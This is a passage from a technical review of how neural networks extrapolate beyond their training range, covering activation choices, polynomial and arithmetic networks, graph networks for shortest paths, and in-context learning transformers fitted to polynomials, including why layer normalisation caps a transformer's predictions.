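The absolute value is another favourable case, because two ReLU units represent it exactly: |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner extrapolates |x| with essentially zero error. Xu and colleagues found that some network settings extrapolated it correctly and others failed. So success is likely but not assured, even when the network can represent the target and the data contain every corner. If some corners lie outside the data, the network is unlikely to extrapolate correctly. For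 example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it won't produce the other forty-seven.

In these cases, the builder needs to know that the target consists of straight pieces and that the training range extends past the last corner, but doesn't need to know any slopes.

### Activations that level off, and one that doesn't

Sigmoid and tanh units level off at both ends, and so do networks made of them. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved this for networks with one input and one output. If the training range is [a, b], there is a constant f₊ such that, far to the right,

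|f(x) − f₊| ≤ C · exp(−κ(x − b)),

and a similar bound holds on the left with its own constant. C and κ depend on the trained weights, and κ can be small, so the output may keep moving for quite a distance outside the range before it settles. A sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues fitted to x² between −3 and 3 settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training output was above 9.

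Rocha and colleagues describe this as a milder failure than ReLU's, with a bounded error, which is true for targets that also level off but not for the parabola. At x = 200 the target is 40,000, so a plateau near 20 is even further off than the tangent line, which reaches 1,191.

Dakhmouche and Gorji also tried a sigmoid network that adds up subnetworks of different depths. Outside the training range, its mean squared error was 0.082 on a sine, compared with 1.172 for a standard network, and 0.149 compared with 0.218 on a quadratic. On a tanh target, its error was higher than the standard network's, at 0.0076 compared with 0.0018. Each subnetwork levels off, so their sum does too, and any such gain must fade with distance. Their results on electricity data are consistent with this, as the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasting window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest.

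Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually grows on both sides of its training range, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. Fitting x² takes units with positive input weights and units with negative ones, and each group grows on its own side. Two mirror-image units sum to x · erf(x/√2), where erf is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, so the sum behaves like |x| far from zero. In a network of 64 units trained between −3 and 3, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Its slopes far outside that range were 5.50 and −5.93, close to the parabola's slopes of ±6 at the edges. Of 15 networks, 14 grew on both sides, and the other ended up with only positive input weights.

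Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target well if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other functions. Matching the activation to the target effectively requires knowing the target's form in advance.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that their predictions tend to drift towards a single value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For squared error, that constant is the mean of the training outputs, and for a classifier it is the share of each class in the training data.

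"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports tests of image and text models on eight datasets, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. It measures each shift by how well a small model can be trained to distinguish the shifted inputs from the training inputs. The larger the shift, the closer the tested models' predictions came to the best constant, meaning the single prediction that would minimize training loss if the model ignored its input. Adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to fool the network, were an exception.

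Kang and colleagues explain why a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend toward a constant. The trained weight matrices respond mainly to the directions in which the hidden vectors of training inputs lie. The hidden vector of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside these directions, so it shrinks as it passes through the later layers, until little is left except the network's added constants (its biases). On two image datasets, they found that these constants alone produce an output very close to the best constant guess. Some of their networks also predicted their own uncertainty, and the predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a general shrinking of the outputs would have made it fall.

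The result of Kang and colleagues is compatible with straight-line predictions that grow without limit, because the two results concern different changes to the input. Rotating a digit makes it look unfamiliar but keeps its overall size about the same, while moving out along a ray makes the input larger without changing its direction. The idealised networks in the proof by Kang and colleagues are ReLU networks without added constants, so multiplying an input by 100 multiplies their output by 100. Rocha and colleagues accordingly limit their claim about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. A feedforward network that fits a polynomial in one variable belongs to this group, unless layer normalisation limits the size of its hidden values, as in a transformer.

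Drift toward average predictions can be useful if the builder knows which default answer is safe, even without knowing the target's form. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming any particular class gives an average reward of −3.5, so a network that falls back on average rewards will abstain.

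### Networks that multiply

Polynomial networks multiply hidden values together, which lets the output curve outside the data. The idea goes back at least to work by Ivakhnenko in 1971. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, analysed a version that adds one factor at a time. Leaving out scaling constants, it is

y₁ = σ(W₁x), yₙ = σ(Wₙx) ∗ yₙ₋₁ for n = 2, …, N,

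where σ is ReLU, each Wₙ is a matrix of weights, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry (the Hadamard product). The output is a weighted sum of the entries of the last vector. Wu and colleagues proved, in the NTK regime, that the output along a ray outside the data is a polynomial of degree at most N. The formula makes this plausible, since doubling the input doubles each of the N factors and so multiplies the output by 2ᴺ. They also extended the straight-line result to ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer.

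If each product of inputs had its own weight, a network with 100 inputs would need a million weights per output for the degree-3 terms alone. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how later designs share weights between terms, so that the number of weights grows only in proportion to the degree. Designers often add activation functions between the factors to stabilise training.

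A network of the right degree can still learn the wrong polynomial. Wu and colleagues state that a degree-2 network trained on d perpendicular unit inputs and their opposites recovers any quadratic form xᵀβx exactly. This can't be true as stated when there is more than one variable. With two variables, x₁² + x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)² have the same values on all four training examples, so no method could recover both. The result could still hold for forms without cross terms. In their experiment on one such form, x₁² + x₂², the network extrapolated well after training on inputs in all directions. It failed when both variables were always positive in training, just as ReLU networks fail on linear targets.

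A network with products came close to the cubic x³ + x² − 10x + 5 outside the training range, where an ordinary network predicted a straight line. The network with products also predicted a curve for cos(2x), though no polynomial can follow a cosine for long. Wu and colleagues also trained networks to do arithmetic on pictures of two handwritten digits, using 90 of the 100 possible pairs and testing on the other 10. Products raised the accuracy on unseen pairs from 44% to 55% in fully connected networks, and from 62% to 83% in convolutional ones, which are designed for images. But every digit had appeared in training, and only the pairings were new. If answers within 1 of the truth also count as correct, the gain almost disappears, with accuracy rising from 88.7% to 88.9% in fully connected networks and from 95.3% to 96.3% in convolutional ones.

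Networks can also extrapolate badly when their degree is too high. Xu and colleagues trained networks with the activation x² on quadratic targets, with inputs between −1 and 1, and tested them between −5 and 5. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but networks with three hidden layers did not. Each layer doubles the degree, so three layers can produce x⁸, which is 390,625 at x = 5. If that term had a leftover coefficient of one in 100,000, it would have almost no effect inside the training range but would add nearly 4 to the true value of 25 for the target x². The degree of a polynomial network also grows with depth, and ten layers of degree 2 give degree 1,024. Building one therefore requires knowing roughly what degree the target has.

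### Mixed activations

Can the network choose for itself? Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, gave a network several activations at once and relied on its preference for simple solutions to select the useful ones. Half of the units in each layer used ReLU, a quarter passed their input through unchanged (the identity), and a quarter squared it. This mixture can build a cubic from two layers of squares, because

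x³ = ½[(x + x²)² − x² − x⁴],

with the identity units carrying x and x² forward until the network needs them.

Zhang and colleagues drew 50 polynomials for each of the degrees 1, 2 and 3, with every coefficient between 0 and 1. The networks had four layers of weights and trained on 50,000 inputs between −1 and 1, and the test inputs ran from −2 to 2. At all three degrees the mixed networks had lower errors than ReLU networks, even on straight lines, which ReLU networks already extrapolate well. The paper plots the spread of the errors without giving figures. For scale, continuing the cubic whose coefficients are all ½ along its tangents from both edges of the training range would give a mean squared error of about 0.39 over the test range, and would miss the true value of 7.5 at x = 2 by 2.5. Half of the test inputs were inside the training range and the rest went no further than ±2, so the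 experiment doesn't show how the mixed networks behave at x = 10.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the designer doesn't need to know the form of the target function. Rocha and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the known fixes work only where a person has built the right structure into the architecture. The polynomial experiment fits both views. Nobody specified the polynomial in advance, but the mixture contained exactly the operations needed to build every polynomial.

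A further experiment is more informative. Zhang and colleagues put the same mixture, with GELU in place of ReLU, into a transformer that predicts the motion of balls. In one task a ball falls under gravity, and its height is a quadratic function of time, which again suits the squares. In the other task two balls collide, and the speed of the first ball afterwards is

((m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂)/(m₁ + m₂),

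where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and v₁ and v₂ the speeds before the collision. This is a ratio, which sums of squares can't represent exactly. The modified transformer had a lower error in both tasks on larger and faster balls than it had trained on. The fastest were only one and a half times as fast as any in training, so this is modest extrapolation, but it is some evidence that the mixture helps on targets outside its own repertoire.

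### Arithmetic units and equation learners

Earlier researchers had put arithmetic operations into networks more directly. The best-known example is the neural arithmetic logic unit of Trask and colleagues (2018). It uses the fact that log a + log b = log(ab), so a weighted sum between a logarithm and an exponential can multiply. With two inputs, the multiplying part of the unit computes

exp(w₁ log a + w₂ log b) = a^w₁ · b^w₂,

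which is the product when both weights are 1. Xu and colleagues cite such units as a case where the architecture contains the nonlinear step and only a linear one remains to learn.

The weights have to be almost exactly right, however. If both are 0.99, the unit's error is about 1% on 2 × 2 but 13% on 1,000 × 1,000. Training is also unstable because the derivative of the output with respect to w₁ is the output times log a, which can vary widely. For a = 0.01 and w₂ = 0, it is about −0.05 when w₁ is 1 and about −460 when w₁ is −1, so a step size that works at the first point can be far too large at the second. The unit also needs a workaround for zero and negative inputs, which have no real logarithm.

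Madsen and Johansen (2020) dropped the logarithm for multiplication. Their unit instead multiplies factors of the form wa + 1 − w, where a weight w of 1 includes the number a and a weight of 0 replaces it with 1. They found it trained more reliably than the earlier units. But in both designs, the builder decides beforehand that the answer is a product or a sum of some of the inputs, and the network only learns which ones.

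Martius and Lampert introduced equation learners in 2016, and Sahoo, Lampert and Martius developed them further in 2018. These networks alternate weighted sums with a wider range of operations, such as sines, cosines and products. If only a few weights are nonzero after training, the network amounts to a short formula.

Sine and cosine activations are particularly hard to train. Xu and colleagues had difficulty optimising networks with cosine activations and limited these tests to one or two inputs. One probable reason is that the network gets a useful signal about the frequency only when it is already close to the right one. If the training inputs run from −L to L, the overlap between two cosines drops to about zero when their frequencies differ by π/L, which is only 0.03 for the range of ±100 that Xu and colleagues used. The mixture of Zhang and colleagues is a similar but smaller set of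 activations, and its squares and identities have no frequency to learn.

### A minimum inside a graph network

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for why some networks extrapolate on problems that look much harder than a parabola. A graph neural network works on points (nodes) joined by edges. Each node holds a vector and updates it in rounds. In each round, a small feedforward network processes the information from each neighbour, and the node combines the results, usually by adding them.

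Consider the length of the shortest path from a starting node. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds it by repeating

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

where dₖ(u) is the shortest distance to u in at most k steps and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If u has neighbours at distances 4 and 7, with edges of length 5 and 1, the new distance is the smaller of 9 and 8. A graph network that combines its neighbours with a minimum instead of a sum has the same structure. Its feedforward part only has to learn an addition, which is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. With a sum, the feedforward part would have to encode the distances in some nonlinear way so that adding them up still revealed the smallest.

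Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths of up to 10. Networks that used the minimum extrapolated well and those that used the sum did not, although the choice mattered much less inside the training range. No path had more than three steps, the number of rounds in the network, so the test covered larger graphs and longer edges but not paths with more steps.

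*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a network of this kind, with suitable weights, approximately carries out one Bellman–Ford step. Part of the proof shows that the network must use the edge lengths to fit the training data well. If it ignored them, it would give the same answer for two training graphs whose correct answers differ by at least 2, so its error could not be below 1 on both, as a good fit requires.

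Small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a long path. If each learned addition gives a result 1% too large and all edges have the same length, the total is about 6% too large after 10 steps and about 45% too large after 70.

The right operation also doesn't make up for poor training data. In a related task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, Xu and colleagues used a network whose final step takes a maximum. It extrapolated well after training on trees or general random graphs, but less well after training on cycles, ladders or graphs where every node has four neighbours. Within each of these last three types, the largest number of neighbours is the same in every graph, so the answer hardly varies during training. For shortest paths, the error was highest when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

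The builder can also put the knowledge into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how three bodies move under gravity, and then tested them on masses twice as large or on distances of 1 to 20 metres, where training had covered only 30 and above. With masses, positions and velocities as inputs, the networks extrapolated poorly. The results improved when each edge also carried the quantity

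m(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³,

where x is the position of one body, and x′ and m are the position and mass of the other. This adds no information that the network didn't already have, but it leaves only linear steps to learn. It is also Newton's law of gravitation, apart from the constant.

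## Transformers trained on polynomials of limited degree

A feedforward network learns one function, while a transformer that learns in context has to infer a new function from the examples in each prompt.

### Learning a function from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up that later polynomial experiments copy. For each training prompt they draw a random function and random inputs, and the transformer is trained with squared error to predict every output from the input-output pairs before it. Because the function changes with every prompt, the transformer has to learn a general way of fitting functions rather than store a single function in its weights.

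The functions were weighted sums of 20 inputs, with inputs and weights both drawn from a normal distribution. The transformer had 12 layers, 8 attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel) and vectors of 256 numbers. It trained on 32 million functions, in 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples, whereas the transformer's normalized mean squared error (NMSE) was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

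Memorization can't explain that accuracy. Picking the closest of the 32 million functions the transformer trained on would have given an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 different functions did almost as well as the original. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect success on new functions. It describes each task by a vector and proves that, with everything else about the prompt fixed, training on diverse vectors can leave a negligible error on a vector that had zero probability in training.

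Garg and colleagues also changed the scale of the numbers. Their transformer did fairly well on functions with larger weights but badly on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. With 40 examples, tripling the function's weights raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.028, at most about 3% of the average squared output. Tripling the inputs instead raised the error to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30.

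### Why least squares doesn't mind larger outputs

Least squares predicts a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, with weights that depend only on the inputs. For example, the line through (−0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6) has the value 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 at x = 1. If both outputs are ten times larger, the weights 1.5 and −0.5 stay the same and the prediction is 8. Least squares is therefore scale equivariant for polynomials of every degree, meaning that multiplying all example outputs by a factor multiplies the prediction by the same factor.

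A method of this kind therefore needs no change when the coefficient scale σ increases. The inputs still lie between −1 and 1, so the multipliers that worked in training remain correct.

Least squares needs an upper limit on the polynomial's degree, but not the exact degree. A straight line fitted to a parabola is wrong however many examples there are. A degree-6 fit to seven or more noise-free points from a parabola returns the parabola, with zeros for the higher coefficients. With a higher limit, the fit needs more examples before it is exact.

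A transformer can in principle carry out this kind of fitting. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, construct one by hand. Its early layers compute the powers of every input without error, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the degree. A last attention layer then combines the powers with the outputs. For straight lines and inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], that last step amounts to

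prediction at x = (average of yᵢ) + 3x · (average of xᵢyᵢ).

This method is scale equivariant, since every term contains exactly one y, although in the proof the network's weights are chosen for outputs up to a fixed limit. It is approximate because its averages come from a finite number of examples. With 40 examples, its mean squared error on lines with coefficients between −1 and 1 would be about 0.013. Trained transformers have an error over a thousand times smaller on the same lines, so they must be using a more accurate method, at least inside the training range.

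Hsu and colleagues also trained transformers on degree-4 polynomials. A standard transformer performed as well as one with the architecture from the construction, and the error fell with more examples and more training prompts, as their theory predicts. Both the theory and the tests cover only functions and inputs drawn from the same distributions as in training.

### Errors as the coefficients grow

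Naim and colleagues used the transformer of Garg and colleagues, with the same depth, number of heads, width and training length, and trained a separate copy on each degree from 1 to 6. Inputs and coefficients ranged from −1 to 1. Prompts grew from 11 input-output pairs to 41 over the first 30,000 steps. They tested on 100 new functions for each of five random seeds, and left out the first n + 1 predictions on a degree-n polynomial because no method can determine the function from so few pairs.

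| Degree | MSE, σ = 1 | MSE, σ = 3 | MSE, σ = 10 | NMSE, σ = 1 | NMSE, σ = 3 | NMSE, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 | 0.00002 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 0.00008 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 29.0 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 31.5 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.3 | 32.9 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.0009 | 0.4 | 37.7 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

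For comparison, Naim and colleagues ran kernel regression on the degree-1 task with a polynomial kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs through their powers. The kernel method's MSE was 0.000022 at σ = 1 and 0.0023 at σ = 10. This error grew roughly in proportion to the squared outputs, so the NMSE stayed at about 0.00005. The transformer was more accurate than the kernel method at σ = 1, but at σ = 10 its error was more than 10,000 times larger.

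Naim and colleagues also built a hybrid. A transformer turns each input into 16 numbers, and ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) then fits the outputs to those numbers. Because the transformer never receives the outputs, the hybrid is scale equivariant by construction. Its MSE rose from 0.0007 at σ = 1 to 0.08 at σ = 10, again roughly in proportion to the squared outputs. The hybrid was much less accurate than the ordinary transformer at σ = 1 but more accurate from σ = 2 onwards. So a transformer can learn features that remain useful when σ grows, and the problem is in the fitting. Naim and colleagues point out that the hybrid depends on somebody knowing that ridge regression is the right way to fit.

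### Why the curves look alike across degrees

At σ = 1 the degree-6 error is a hundred times the degree-1 error, as one might expect of a harder task. By σ = 10 it is only 1.4 times as large, so the degree of the polynomial has little effect and most of the error comes from something common to all degrees.

That common factor is most likely the size of the outputs. With inputs between −1 and 1, the average squared output is 0.44σ² for degree 1 and 0.65σ² for degree 6, so outputs of every degree leave their training range at about the same σ. A calculation for straight lines, whose training outputs all lie between −2 and 2, supports this. It assumes a predictor that is exactly right when the true value is in that range and otherwise answers 2 or −2, whichever is closer.

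| σ | Transformer | Exact up to ±2, then cut off | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 44.4 |

The imaginary predictor accounts for most of the transformer's error at every scale. This doesn't prove that the transformer makes the same mistakes, since different mistakes can produce the same average error, but Naim and colleagues did find that predictions level off at fixed limits, which they call boundary values. Levelling off also explains why the error grows slowly at first, since only one output in eight is larger than 2 at σ = 2, compared with about 80% at σ = 10.

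Relative error is even slightly lower for higher degrees, with an NMSE at σ = 3 of 0.07 for degree 3 and 0.15 for degree 1. The training outputs of higher-degree polynomials are more spread out, so a given test output is more likely to resemble one from training.

It is less clear why the transformer of Garg and colleagues coped better with tripled weights. One possible reason is that its training data came from normal distributions, which have no upper limit, so outputs three times the typical size appeared a few times in every thousand. But an early version of the polynomial work reported that switching from uniform to normal draws made no difference. Garg and colleagues also used 20 inputs where the polynomial work used one, and neither study varies the number of inputs while holding the rest of the set-up fixed.

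Depth and feedforward layers seem to matter little for success inside the training range. A transformer with two attention layers and nothing else also reached an error of 0.00 (to two decimals) on degrees 1 to 3 at σ = 1. At σ = 10, its MSE on straight lines was 39, close to the 44 obtained by always predicting zero.

### Wider training ranges

If the model fails because outputs fall outside the training range, training on a wider range should help. Naim and colleagues trained four copies of the degree-1 transformer with inputs and coefficients between −a and a, for a = 1, 5, 10 and 100, and tested each on inputs between −1 and 1.

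| Training range | Average squared output in training | MSE, σ = 1 | MSE, σ = 5 | MSE, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 1,144 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 11 million | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Moderate widening reduces error on large functions but increases it on small ones. At σ = 10, the ±10 model has an NMSE of about 0.01, compared with 0.65 for the original. At σ = 1, its error is 0.13, or 29% of the average squared output, while the original model is almost perfect.

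The ±100 model has errors in the thousands on functions whose values never exceed 20, but the second column suggests that this is due to the scale of its training outputs. Dividing each model's error at σ = 1 by its average squared training output gives 0.00002, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0002, so relative to the numbers it trained on, the ±100 model is about as precise as the ±5 and ±10 models. The largest outputs dominate squared error, so an error of 50 adds little to the training loss when typical outputs are in the thousands. Naim and colleagues also do not treat this case as evidence of an architectural limit, because the targets became so much larger and more variable.

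The ±5 model's error climbs from 0.03 to 1.61, even though its training outputs went up to 30 and no test output at σ = 10 exceeds 20. The reason may be that outputs above 10 never came with inputs between −1 and 1 during training. A prompt with all 41 inputs in that interval is also practically impossible when the inputs come from ±5. The test is therefore unusual in two ways even before σ leaves the training range, and widening the interval for each number separately doesn't cover every combination of numbers.

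### Longer training and structured examples

Naim and colleagues measured the degree-1 model's error every 20,000 steps and found that once it had settled into a narrow band, longer training did not reduce it. They concluded that longer training is unlikely to help outside the range either, which is plausible, but they made all these measurements at σ = 1. In the early version, increasing the number of parameters from 9.5 million to 38 million brought no significant improvement. Garg and colleagues found that larger models did considerably better on some shifted prompts, but those prompts changed the directions of the inputs and kept their overall size, so the two findings are compatible.

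Two other training schemes were meant to show the model the structure of the problem. One used only constants and multiples of x, since every straight line is a sum of the two, and the other used lines with a fixed set of ratios between the two coefficients. Both did much worse than training on random lines, even at σ = 1, where their errors were 0.11 and 0.01. At σ = 10 their errors were 45 and 44, no better than always answering zero. Because the schemes already did poorly at σ = 1, the experiment mostly shows that they are poor training and provides little evidence about extrapolation.

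### Unseen inputs of the same size

Extrapolation can also fail when the inputs are no larger in magnitude than those in training. Naim and colleagues trained a degree-1 transformer on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it between −1 and 0. If the coefficients are symmetric around zero, as in the other runs, the outputs have exactly the same distribution as in training. The error still rose sharply as soon as the inputs entered the new interval.

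The hand-built transformer shows how a method can be right on one interval and badly wrong on its mirror image. Its last layer contains fixed multipliers that suit one distribution of inputs. For inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and a large number of examples, the correct rule is

prediction at x = 4A − 6B + (12B − 6A)x,

where A is the average of yᵢ and B is the average of xᵢyᵢ. For the constant function 1, A is 1 and B is ½, and the rule gives 1 everywhere. On [−1, 0] the same function has B = −½, and the rule gives 7 − 12x, which is 13 at x = −0.5. Least squares avoids this because it recomputes its multipliers from the inputs in each prompt. Nobody has shown that the trained transformer works like the hand-built one, and its errors need not be this large. The example does show that near-perfect accuracy on one interval is compatible with a rule that only holds there.

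Transformers sometimes handle a new type of function better than a new range of inputs. Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, trained a small transformer on polynomials and then gave it examples whose outputs were cut off at a ceiling, which it had never seen in training. With enough examples, it predicted a smoothed version of the cut-off curve. Near the edges, where examples were scarce, it sometimes went back to the original polynomial. Cutting off outputs keeps them inside the training range, so this test didn't involve larger numbers.

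### Degrees missing from training

To study degree extrapolation, Naim and colleagues compared four training schedules, each totaling 500,000 steps, and tested the trained models on degrees 1 to 8 with σ from 1 to 10.

| Degrees in training | Steps on each degree | Missing degrees below the highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500,000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100,000 | none |
| 1, 3, 5 | about 167,000 | 2, 4 |
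| 1, 9 | 250,000 | 2 to 8 |

The schedules with gaps sometimes did better than the others on the skipped degrees when σ was large, and in several cases they were about as accurate as the others at σ = 1. Degrees above the highest in training remained difficult under every schedule.

These two results involve different kinds of generalization. A quadratic is also a degree-5 polynomial whose top three coefficients are zero, which is the middle of the training range for each. Filling a gap is therefore interpolation between coefficients, although having all the higher coefficients near zero at once is rare. In 250,000 training steps on degree 9, which amount to 16 million functions, only one or two would have all seven coefficients above the quadratic term within 0.1 of zero. A degree-8 polynomial, by contrast, uses powers that a model trained up to degree 5 has never fitted.

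On [−1, 1], the missing powers should matter little, because the higher powers there look much like mixtures of lower ones. The best degree-5 fit to a random degree-8 polynomial with coefficients between −1 and 1 has a mean squared error of about 0.0006, the same as the transformer's error on the degree-5 functions it trained on. At σ = 10, the best fit has an error of 0.06, while the transformer trained on degree 5 has an error of 33 on degree-5 functions. So if a transformer trained on degree 5 has a much larger error on degree 8, the main cause must be the size of the outputs or the method of fitting, not the missing powers. Degree would matter more on a wider interval. With inputs up to ±2 and σ = 1, the best degree-5 fit would have an error of about 30, or 2% of the average squared output.

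Naim and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in their schedules, which is that each model trained on one degree after another and never on a mixture. When training moves to a new degree, the weights change to suit the new task and the error on earlier degrees can rise again, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A poor result on degree 1 may therefore mean that the model lost an ability it once had, and a good result on degree 2 may come from the order of training. The last stage of the 1, 3, 5 schedule consists entirely of degree-5 polynomials, so the final model may be closer to a degree-5 model with unusual starting weights than to a model of all three degrees. For this reason, Naim and colleagues use these runs only to show that changing the schedule doesn't remove the failure, and say that a clean test of degree interpolation would need training on a mixture of degrees.

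Earlier in 2025, *Two in context learning tasks with complex functions* (Naim and Asher, 2025) gave a much more hopeful reading of the same kind of test, presenting success on missing degrees as a surprising capacity to generalise. A model trained on degrees 1, 3 and 5 did better on degrees 2 and 4 than on degree 5. Once test values went beyond ±2, it also did better on degrees 1 and 2 than models trained on each of those degrees alone. Naim and Asher suggested that having to predict unfamiliar classes of function pushes a model away from memorising. They also offered a plainer explanation, that higher degrees produce a wider spread of outputs in training, so more of the test values are familiar. The second explanation fits the rest of the evidence better. If it is right, the advantage should fade for higher degrees with large coefficients, where outputs are far beyond anything in training,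 and Naim and Asher observed this fading.

Wilcoxson and colleagues come closest to the mixture that Naim and colleagues call for. They drew the highest degree at random between 0 and 11 for each prompt, so degrees were mixed throughout training and forgetting was not an issue. They built the functions from Chebyshev polynomials, such as 2x² − 1 and 4x³ − 3x, which stay between −1 and 1 when x does and so prevent extreme outputs. With few examples, the transformer was more accurate than a least-squares fit of degree 11, which needs 12 examples to be exact. The transformer had learned what typical functions look like, and most of them have a lower degree. With many examples, least squares was more accurate. Wilcoxson and colleagues didn't test degrees above 11 or leave any lower degree out of training, so a clean experiment on missing degrees is still to be done.

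### Higher degrees and larger coefficients in other tasks

Models that process polynomials as strings of symbols have similar difficulties with coefficients. In *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities* (2021), transformers that learned to simplify expressions with small or medium coefficients did much worse on larger ones. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) reports the same weakness in transformers trained to split a polynomial into simpler ones. The paper addresses it with further training on examples from the new range, which extends the range the model can handle but still leaves a limit.

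*Learning and Generalizing Polynomials in Simulation Metamodeling* (2023) reports that neural networks do clearly worse outside their training distribution as the order of the polynomial rises. It also reports that networks trained on widely spread inputs produced many extreme relative errors when tested on inputs with a narrower spread, much as the ±10 transformer did poorly on small functions.

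The best result on higher degrees comes from exact algebra. *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025) uses a transformer to guide an algorithm that solves systems of polynomial equations. For systems in four variables, the transformer trained only on total degree 2 but sped up the algorithm on total degrees 3, 4, 6 and 8, by a factor of up to 1.8. This kind of extrapolation is easier than predicting a value, for two reasons. The transformer only has to give useful guidance, so it can sometimes be wrong and still save time. The arithmetic also takes place in finite fields with 7, 31 or 127 elements, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock, so coefficients can't outgrow the ones in training, however high the degree.

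In *Learning advanced mathematical computations from examples* (2020), "degree" means the number of equations in a system. Transformers trained to predict whether systems of 2 to 5 equations are stable were right for 78.7% of systems with 6. In the paper's tests on altered distributions, accuracy fell mostly on the larger systems. The paper suggests that this was because their input sequences were much longer than those in training.

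## How normalisation and attention limit a transformer's predictions

The transformers of Naim and colleagues make similar errors on polynomials of every degree once the coefficients grow, which suggests a cause in the architecture. Part of the cause is the normalisation step just before the output, which rescales every vector to a limited size and so provably gives the prediction a fixed maximum. But removing this step doesn't fix the model.

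### Boundary values

Naim and colleagues moved the query x, the input whose output the model has to predict, further and further outside the training range. The predictions follow the polynomial at first, then level off at one constant for large positive x and another for large negative x. These boundary values depend on the trained model but not on the polynomial or the examples in the prompt.

The table gives estimates for models that use small feedforward networks, instead of linear maps, to convert numbers into vectors and back. This change made little difference to the errors.

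| Degree | Limit for large positive x | Limit for large negative x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −1.13 | 2.04 |
| 5 | −2.39 | 1.68 |
| 6 | −0.46 | 0.48 |

For the function g(x) = x, the degree-1 model's prediction at a very large x is therefore about −0.39, which has the wrong sign. These limits apply as the query grows. The same model can produce larger values, since it accurately predicts outputs close to 2 inside its training range.

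Transformers trained on functions of ten inputs behave the same way. Naim and colleagues tested 20 functions with 40 examples each, moving the query outwards along every axis in both directions. The predictions settled at finite values, which differed between axes and between the two directions.

### Why the output has a maximum

Layer normalisation standardises a vector z before it applies its learned scale γ and shift β. At that point the squared entries add up to

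Σᵢ (zᵢ − m)² / (s² + ε) = d · s² / (s² + ε) ≤ d,

where d is the number of entries, and m and s² are their mean and variance. The result is therefore never longer than √d. The vector (1, 2, 6), for example, becomes (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), which has length √3, and (1000, 2000, 6000) becomes the same vector. With the learned scale and shift,

length of LN(z) ≤ γₘₐₓ · √d + |β|,

where γₘₐₓ is the largest entry of γ in size and |β| is the length of β.

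The transformer computes its prediction from the normalised vector at the query's position. If this readout is a weighted sum with weights w plus a constant c, then

|prediction| ≤ |w| · (γₘₐₓ · √d + |β|) + |c|

for every prompt and every query. In these models d is 256, so √d is 16. Naim and colleagues prove that any continuous readout has some such limit B, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a largest value. The proof also covers RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, and their models with RMSNorm level off too.

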